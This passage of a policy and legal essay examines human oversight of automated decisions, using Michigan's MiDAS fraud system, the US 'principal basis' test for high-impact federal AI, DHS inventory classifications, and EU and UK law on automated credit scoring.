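MiDAS then sent a questionnaire about whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. The logic trees treated three of them as fraud, even if the person had answered "no" to the first question: that the person needed the money, that someone else had reported for them, or that someone else had filed the claim.

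People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they did not reply, the rules treated silence as intentional misrepresentation. The agency's previous form had warned of this, but the new one did not, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. The new form also left out the facts behind the accusation.

Many people had little chance of seeing the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The email alerts mentioned neither eligibility nor fraud. MiDAS sent letters to the last address on file and kept using that address after mail came back undelivered. Failure to reply is evidence of lying only if liars are less likely than honest people to reply, and someone who never receives the questionnaire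 can't answer it, whether honest or not.

For an overpayment of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, plus repayment and interest of 1 percent a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. If someone did not protest within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. The state could then intercept their tax refunds and garnish their wages.

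### The state's reviews

In its first review, the state examined 22,427 fraud findings and concluded that 20,965 (93 percent) did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. In August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* gave a more complete count, covering 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The software started all of these cases but referred some to an investigator.

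| | Resolved by the software | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The 41-percentage-point gap does not measure the value of human review, because the state did not assign cases to the two groups at random. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, and this rule alone could produce the gap. Suppose 40 percent of findings against people who had replied were wrong, whether the software or an investigator made them. If 75 percent of the software's cases and 7 percent of the investigators' cases involved no reply, reviewers would have overturned 85 and 44 percent of them, respectively. These percentages are hypothetical, but the US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it examined were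 automatic decisions against people who had not replied.

The comparison could also understate what investigators contributed, because they may have received harder cases and the review covered only findings of fraud. Cases in which an investigator rightly dropped a flag do not appear in the table. The 44 percent is the share of investigators' fraud findings that the state later reversed, not the error rate for all their decisions.

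The division between automated findings and those involving staff is uncertain because it depends on how much an employee must do before a decision counts as theirs. In May 2017 the state counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but the August count was 22,589. The August figures attribute 64 percent of all findings to the software, whereas the agency had also estimated that only 14.8 percent might have come from "auto-adjudication" as the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit used the term.

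A reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest, because the state reversed findings based on averaged wages when employers did not supply weekly figures, as often happened. But the state also withdrew about 9,900 findings that had gone to an investigator, which shows, even without a comparison group, that human involvement was a weak safeguard.

### What the employees did

An employee could open a case, type in a mailed reply, record that no reply had arrived, or issue the finding. In the case record, the word "batch" appeared beside each stage that the software handled instead. An employee who issued a finding used the same logic trees as the software. If the claimant had not replied, the trees required a finding of fraud, so the employee lacked both the evidence and the freedom to reach a different result.

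Hyon Pak's case shows how small a part people could play in a fraud finding. He had answered three questionnaires by hand in 2012 and ignored two more that he thought were duplicates. In December 2014 an employee entered his old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases against him. The software closed them about four hours later. Another employee later swore that she had decided the cases herself and that Pak had not responded to the questions he was sent. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

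Michelle Davison's case received more attention. Employees' names appear beside every stage but one, and an examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved. The agency had sent the questionnaire to an address in Flint that Davison had probably left, and a later letter to that address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she phoned the agency and gave the address of a homeless shelter. Nobody resent the questionnaire, and 17 days after her call the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

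The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the reversals in cases with staff involvement. Reviewers had by then examined 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, wrongly assuming that people earn the same amount every week. An employee could have checked the arithmetic without finding this error. In another 15 percent, or about 1,000 cases, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new, which the original investigators might also have learned if they had reached the person.

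The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had also urged it to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the result too punitive. That hesitation may have protected some honest claimants. CSG did propose that examiners review the software's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

Some employees eventually helped stop the system by telling the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that it was finding fraud too often. She switched off the automatic findings in August 2015. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, she still told the Labor Department the next month that her staff had found no rule against automatic findings. In November, the department concluded that the agency had violated federal law. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely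 on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### The lawsuits

The first federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement in February 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to review past findings, send fraud notices by post as well as email, match wages to particular weeks and delay collection during appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

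Claimants in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) argued that the agency had violated their right to due process under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they could claim damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* sets out two exceptions: damages are not available if the constitution gives another branch of government the duty to enforce the right, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

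Three months later, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement for people whose money was wrongly collected after an automated fraud finding. A judge gave final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The agency had separately begun refunding more than $20.8 million after its reviews. In the interim review, it owed a refund in only 13 percent of reversed cases because it had often collected nothing.

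*Cahoo*, a federal case from 2017, concerned whether individual officials and contractors were responsible. In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit allowed the due process claim to continue. Taking the claimants' allegations as true, it held that people had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state took their property (Justia, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019).

The District Court later found "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures failed basic due process requirements. The questionnaires did not adequately explain the accusation, and the fraud notices did not explain why the agency thought a false statement was deliberate. But the court refused to let the claimants sue as a class because their experiences differed too much, including in how far employees were involved. Some individual cases were also complicated. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22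 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and two other plaintiffs had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies.

In 2021 the district court allowed claims to proceed against four defendants:

- Moffett-Massey, the agency's director
- Stephen Geskey, its policy chief, who testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud
- FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS
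- CSG, the consultant that also managed the project

FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, but the court rejected this defense.

The Sixth Circuit ended the case against the two officials in 2023 by granting them qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. By then the facts looked different from those alleged in 2019. None of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent them notices, allowed 30 days for a protest, and collected money only months or years later. The majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned this procedure, and did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. It added that the result would have been the same if employees had carried out every step. The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide, because in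 her view the harm occurred when the agency issued the finding, before the claimants had a proper chance to answer.

The plaintiffs settled with the contractors and dropped the suit in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*), so the litigation ended without a judgment holding any official or contractor liable. The examiners did not become a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, but the courts did not assign responsibility to the people who chose the rules either.

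### What a mismatch can establish

The Sixth Circuit majority ruled for the officials but wrote that it "does not make sense" to let a computer program make fraud findings that depend on a claimant's intent. If the weekly wages are accurate, a mismatch between two records can show that someone received too much money, but not whether they lied, confused net pay with gross pay, or thought their employer would report their earnings.

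In most of the cases where the final review reversed the software's fraud finding, the state concluded that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

An agency can recover an overpayment without finding that anyone lied. It can therefore act when people ignore its letters, even if it has tens of thousands of cases and cannot interview everyone. The District Court made a similar distinction about averaged wages, which it considered acceptable for investigating an overpayment but not as the only basis for a fraud finding. If an unanswered letter led only to repayment, the agency would still make errors, but a person who missed a letter would not face a fourfold penalty and a record of dishonesty.

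Before finding fraud, someone needed to contact the claimant, explain the mismatch and consider the answer. Requiring an employee to approve each finding would not have solved the problem if the employee saw only the mismatch and the missing reply. An employee who could not reach the claimant and had no other evidence of intent could record an overpayment but had no basis for finding fraud.

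## The US federal "principal basis" test

Michigan's agency had no settled view of how much an employee must do for a decision to count as the employee's own. US federal agencies face the same question with every AI tool that affects people's rights, jobs or access to services. If the tool's output is a **principal basis** for a decision, the agency must test the tool, monitor it and, where appropriate, offer an appeal. These duties don't apply when the output only supports a decision that an official reaches on other grounds.

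Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that used the same phrase. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, emphasize how much the two have in common, though Vought dropped the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to let people opt out. (Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum.)

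### High-impact AI and its safeguards

AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
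- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The definition requires "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so an output can qualify even if the official also relied on something else, such as an interview. Vought does not specify how much weight an output must have to be a principal basis, but he states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

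He also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Several involve judgments about trust, including pre-employment screening, access to government facilities, law enforcement risk assessments and benefit fraud detection. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must document the reasons and notify the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The wording is slightly circular, because the list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for decisions in these categories, and an agency rebutting the presumption would dispute whether its AI serves as one.

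Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the memorandum. The memorandum would therefore not cover the Defense Department's eVetting, which follows fixed rules, or Michigan's MiDAS, even if a federal agency had run MiDAS.

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
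2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who use it to interpret its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
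7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

A chief AI officer can waive any of these for a particular tool after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or safely stop using noncompliant tools.

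Human oversight is one of the seven duties required for high-impact tools, but agencies also cite it as the reason a tool is not high-impact, which exempts them from all seven.

### Whether the memorandum covers security clearances

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. Vought does not mention clearance systems, and no public document appears to settle whether they qualify. The statutory definition he cites covers systems that involve intelligence activities, systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and systems that agencies must protect as classified. Routine personnel management software does not count as mission-critical. A database of applicants' questionnaires looks much like personnel software, while a tool that compares applicants with classified counterintelligence records is more likely to be exempt. The memo may therefore apply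 to some of DCSA's tools and not others.

If a clearance tool is not exempt, it could easily be high-impact, because a clearance controls access to classified information and often to a job. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses in a public inventory, so outsiders may not learn that DCSA has such a tool. The department would still have to publish a summary of any decision that a tool presumed to be high-impact did not meet the definition.

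If the tool is exempt, Vought refers agencies to other policies, such as the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI and the intelligence community's AI ethics principles. SEAD 4 governs the clearance decision whether or not the tool is exempt, but it sets adjudicative standards and does not require software testing.

Suitability decisions are easier to classify, because they determine who can hold a federal job and Vought's list names pre-employment screening. However, the exemption depends on the system rather than the decision, so suitability applicants would also lose the safeguards if DCSA handled their cases on an exempt system.

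### The personnel office's interpretation

In August 2026 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told agencies how to apply the test to hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) argued that an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the work. He concluded that four uses are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting decisions about applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring. OPM consulted OMB, but these conclusions are not OMB's official determinations and do not cover clearances.

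Whether a tool is exempt depends on what justifies the decision. Kupor denies that human oversight alone is enough. Suppose software reports that an applicant lacks a required year of experience. If an official reads the résumé and reaches the same conclusion, the résumé justifies the rejection, which would stand without the software's report. If the official approves the report without opening the résumé, the report is the only reason for the rejection.

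He therefore calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". Where officials merely ratify outputs without examining the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact even if its procedures include a review step. His conditions vary with the kind of output:

| Output | Conditions for treating it as support |
|---|---|
| Flag in a file before a job offer | Staff check the source documents before acting on any flag that would remove a candidate. The absence of a flag does not replace an official's certification. |
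| Summary of an applicant's documents | It identifies the documents it relies on. The official reviews the whole package, and the agency checks samples for accuracy. |
| Recommendation that an applicant is unqualified | The official records an independent conclusion based on the application. Restating the AI's reasons is not enough. |
| Score or ranking | The official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and confirms that it is correct. |

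If nobody can trace a score in this way, Kupor considers it a likely principal basis even if an official certifies it. The adjudicator in the invented clearance case could not trace the applicant's score of "84 out of 100," so the score would probably be high-impact by that standard.

Some of the conditions are weaker than they look. An official may review the derivation of a score "in summary form", and the software that produced the score might also write the summary. Kupor also wants agencies to ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. An ordinary case file can't show this, because it records only what the official decided after seeing the output.

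Agencies must still verify that tools outside the high-impact category apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate people with disabilities, and protect applicants' data, and that each hiring action remains auditable. Applicants must also keep any existing right to have an adverse eligibility decision reconsidered.

### Two reviewers and a ranked list

Suppose 200 people apply for a federal auditing job. Software scores them against the agency's plan, which awards points for relevant experience, and the agency will interview the top 15.

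One reviewer, Rivera, reopens the record and compares every application with the plan. She finds that the software gave the 31st-ranked applicant no points for two years of Army audit work because the résumé used a military job title. She moves the applicant up to 9th and notes the page that supports the change. For applicants whose positions she doesn't change, she records the experience that earned their points. She used the software's ranking to organize her work, but she based the result on the applications and the plan.

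The other reviewer, Cole, checks that the list contains 15 names, writes "best qualified under the scoring plan" and signs. He has the authority to change the ranking, but his file contains no reason for the result except the scores. The ranking is a principal basis for his decision, even if every score is correct.

Now suppose Rivera reads only the top 15 applications. She has independent reasons for choosing those people, but the score is the only reason the agency rejected the other 185. She would never find the Army auditor. An agency that described her work as "human review of candidates" would have applied the test to the wrong part of the process.

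Reading all 200 applications at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, compared with two and a half for the top 15. The agency could legitimately save the difference by treating the ranking as high-impact and testing the software, without claiming that someone read the other applications.

### How agencies classify their tools

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relies heavily on the distinction between support and principal basis. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that, of the active uses in its January 2026 inventory, DHS classified 51 as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of the 46, DHS argued that the technology had a supportive function.

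One of them is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people. DHS reasoned that its outputs were "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. But *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a confidence score for each address. An officer still decides where to go, but the map strongly affects which places the officer considers.

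DHS has sometimes classified a tool as high-impact even when officers had discretion over how to use its output. ICE's "Hurricane Score" rated noncitizens from one to five on their likelihood of evading the authorities while their cases were pending. Officers "may then consider this score", according to the inventory entry Hendrix reported, yet DHS classified it as high-impact. ICE retired the score in 2026, along with an AI résumé screener also classified as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. It is unclear whether the cost of the safeguards influenced either decision.

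DHS published that updated inventory in July, about three months after the deadline for compliance. It had reclassified several tools:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers from high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the information about its safeguards.
- DHS also downgraded a database of visa applications that uses facial recognition to help detect fraud. It explained that the tool worked as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for any decision.
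- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool called "Answer Engine" to high-impact, but said the requirement for an appeal process did not apply.
- ICE changed a license plate tool back to a pilot, a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also removed the entries on safeguards.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that every downgrade should at least have a written justification. A justification lets readers assess the decision. They can dispute DHS's description of the visa database as a search function, for example, but the traveler tool's entry gives no reasons for them to assess.

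The share of high-impact tools varies widely between departments, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*:

| Agency | High-impact share of its 2025 inventory |
|---|---|
| NASA | Under 1% (1 of 425) |
| Health and Human Services | Under 1% (2 of nearly 450) |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |

These figures cannot show which agencies misclassify their tools, because agencies use AI for different purposes. Few of NASA's tools are likely to affect anyone's rights. The low figure for Health and Human Services is more surprising, because the definition specifically covers health and safety.

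Changes to individual entries are more informative. In 2024 the department listed a tool that would process reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which to handle first. A similar entry for 2025 describes only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department determined that this use was not high-impact. The new classification may be reasonable if the tool no longer sets priorities, but if it still does, a child's case could wait because of a ranking that the inventory no longer mentions. Another planned tool would make the "first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, but the department did not list it even as presumed high-impact.

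Completing the inventory's fields does not settle these questions. The Government Accountability Office found in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency.

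A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman objected that the directive requires no independent review and sets no expiry date for waivers. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly certification should still apply to the seven minimum practices. The new power matters more for DHS's own prohibitions, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

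### The argument over "support"

Critics think the test gives agencies a reason to describe an influential tool as mere support. An agency that admits its officials rely on a tool takes on seven duties, while one that claims they review its output independently mainly has to document that claim. The agency that benefits from the description also writes it. Its chief AI officer can overrule the classification, and the agency must report its determination to OMB, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it.

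Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the phrase "principal basis" a loophole. She argues that an AI system selects what to include and ignore before anyone sees its output, and that the reader cannot unsee that output. One of her examples is a surveillance tower that, according to DHS, "merely alerts" border agents when it detects a person. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

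Her argument about selection is strong, and it applies equally to evidence packages and ranked lists. Her argument about influence goes too far if it means that nobody can review an output independently after reading it. Judges read arguments from both sides and can still reach their own conclusions. How well reviewers resist a machine's output is an empirical question that experiments with child-welfare workers and judges have examined. If any influence made an output a principal basis, the word "principal" would add nothing, and ordinary search results might qualify.

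The tower example also involves two decisions, whether to send an agent and whether to make an arrest. The alert is the only basis for sending the agent, but the arrest may have an independent basis in what the agent sees and hears at the scene. Whether the tower is high-impact then depends partly on whether an encounter with armed agents is itself a significant effect, as Froude believes.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes a more limited criticism in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). He considers OPM's guidance generally positive but worries that AI summaries and recommendations can greatly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards. The Biden White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* used a broader test. As Friedler and Selbst note, it covered systems with the potential to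 "meaningfully impact" people, which would include many support tools.

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, gives the case against wider coverage. He says agencies had been too cautious and often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks accusations of misuse, while others in the agency benefit. Many employees therefore do nothing, but "freezing isn't free". Hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and applicants may accept other jobs while they wait. If software that highlights relevant lines in a résumé needed a full impact assessment, some agencies would probably go without it.

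Starr's argument works best for tools like that one, because an official can check a highlighted line in seconds. It is weaker for a tool that rejects 185 people unread. Kupor and Anex-Ries both point out that the high-impact label does not prohibit a tool, so they disagree mainly about where the safeguards are worthwhile. Part of the difficulty is that an agency must follow either all seven practices or none, unless it obtains a waiver. A short accuracy test and a record of each output would suit many support tools better than either extreme, and would give agencies less reason to argue over the label.

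### Evidence that a review was independent

An agency using Kupor's template to claim that a tool is not high-impact describes its workflow. That description can show that officials are supposed to read the record, but not that they actually read it.

Access logs offer some evidence of whether Cole reviewed the applications. If he never opened one, he did not review it, and if he opened 200 in 20 minutes, he could not have read them properly. But a log showing that a document was open for ten minutes does not prove that he read it, and if an agency judged officials by their logs, they would learn to leave files open without reading them.

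Written reasons are better evidence when they contain something the software did not supply, such as Rivera's note about the Army résumé. An agency can also compare officials' reasons with the AI's text to find those who merely restate it. This comparison would miss officials who paraphrase the text, or who adopt the AI's conclusion and then search the file for support. The evidence would be more convincing if the official recorded a provisional view before seeing the output.

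The rate at which officials override the software is harder to interpret. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a reviewer never overrides a correct output, so *f* is zero. If the software is wrong 2 percent of the time and the reviewer catches every error, the override rate is 2 percent. If the software is wrong 10 percent of the time and the reviewer catches one error in five, the override rate is also 2 percent, but 8 percent of the final decisions are wrong. An agency that knows only the override rate can't tell these situations apart.

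It can measure *c* directly by mixing **seeded cases**, which are test cases with known answers, with real ones. If a reviewer gets 50 files with a planted error in the output and corrects 45, that is good evidence that they pay attention to that kind of error. If they correct only ten, they are mostly accepting the output.

An agency could also test Kupor's condition that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. It would randomly assign similar files to officials who see the AI's output and officials who don't. If the first group reaches the software's answer in 99 of 100 files and the second in only 85, the output is probably changing at least 14 decisions in every 100. The agency could then no longer claim that its officials would have decided the same way without the software, though the test would not show whether the changes are improvements.

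Tests like these resemble the testing and monitoring that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI. An agency with good evidence that its reviews are independent will therefore have done part of the work that the exemption excuses it from. Under Kupor's template, agencies should reconsider their determination if an audit shows that the review controls are not working, but the template does not specify how often they must conduct audits.

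## The SCHUFA credit score and European law

The US "principal basis" test concerns agencies that run a tool and make the decision themselves. In consumer lending, one company often computes a score and another decides whether to lend, so each can claim that the other is responsible for a refusal. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the score can itself be a decision about the applicant.

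### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. To produce it, SCHUFA groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries that she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

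The lender had made the decision but probably could not explain the score, since a company that buys a score generally does not know how the agency calculated it. It could have referred questions back to SCHUFA, which knew the method but denied making the decision.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score fell under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

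### Article 22 and the court's reasoning

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

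The article covers any kind of automated processing, so it would probably have applied to a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which would fall outside the US test because it used fixed rules.

SCHUFA's defense was that the lender made the decision. The CJEU instead examined the score, and found that it met all three conditions of Article 22:

1. It is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
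2. It rests solely on automated processing, because SCHUFA's software calculates it from personal data.
3. It significantly affects the person, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

The bank's employee matters only to the third condition. A bank cannot take the score outside Article 22 simply by having an employee sign each refusal, because the signature does not change how SCHUFA produced the score or how strongly the bank relies on it.

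The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to extra information about automated decisions, including the logic involved. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the lender could not provide it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

One weakness of the ruling is that it depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of the banks' practice in concluding that the score was a decision. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information when the bank does not. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. The court could have left the lender responsible and required it to obtain an explanation from SCHUFA,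 but a small lender might have little power to make SCHUFA reveal a trade secret.

The court's reasoning may apply beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. A company that scores job applicants could count as making decisions about them if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score.

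The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorizes SCHUFA's scores, and did not ban them itself. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it does, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

### What a person must be told about a score

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit. The agency said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data.

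An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not explain the result. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute reached the CJEU, which set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what the agency had to explain to her.

A court-appointed expert had recommended giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

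The CJEU put more weight on whether she could understand the answer. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data, in a form that lets them contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. It might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

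The invented clearance applicant with the hospital bill had a financial risk score of 84 out of 100. She might learn from an explanation of this kind that the score would have been 61 without the $2,100 account, and she could reply that the account duplicated part of the hospital debt. But she would not learn whether an account of that size should count for so much. A company whose model uses dozens of factors could also choose to mention only the changes that make the score look reasonable.

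A clear explanation can also be false. The CJEU said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the score it had shown CK and the profile that led to her being refused. CK could spot the mismatch because the score was good and the profile was bad, but a smaller mismatch would have been much harder to notice.

If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot decide in advance to deny access to all such information, as an Austrian law generally did.

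The CJEU's ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If a lender considers a score alongside other evidence, the applicant may have a weaker claim to an explanation, even if the score contributed to the refusal.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the problem through the design of the software. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

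- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

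Article 14 is mainly about what the overseer can do. A loan officer who understands a score and can reject it, but never does, might fit its description of an overseer. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that officer's record of never rejecting a score would be evidence that the score was the real decision. The power to stop a faulty system also does not help applicants a lender has already refused.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU adopted an amending law on June 29, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

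The act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates it. A European tool used only for security clearances could well be exempt. If the same tool also screened applicants for ordinary jobs, the exclusion would not cover that use.

### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes scoring. The government can define in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

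The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, as Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making*. They remove most of the ban. Organizations can automate significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and act before the decision takes effect. They should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organization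 should also record what the reviewer did.

These criteria cover the reviewer's authority, information and competence, but they do not mention whether the reviewer has enough time for each case.

The ICO also differs from the CJEU on when the decision occurs. The ICO's *What is ADM?* classifies producing a risk score as profiling, and places the automated decision at the point when someone sets a premium based on the score without meaningful human involvement. Someone in OQ's position in Britain might therefore have no claim against the agency that produced the score. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

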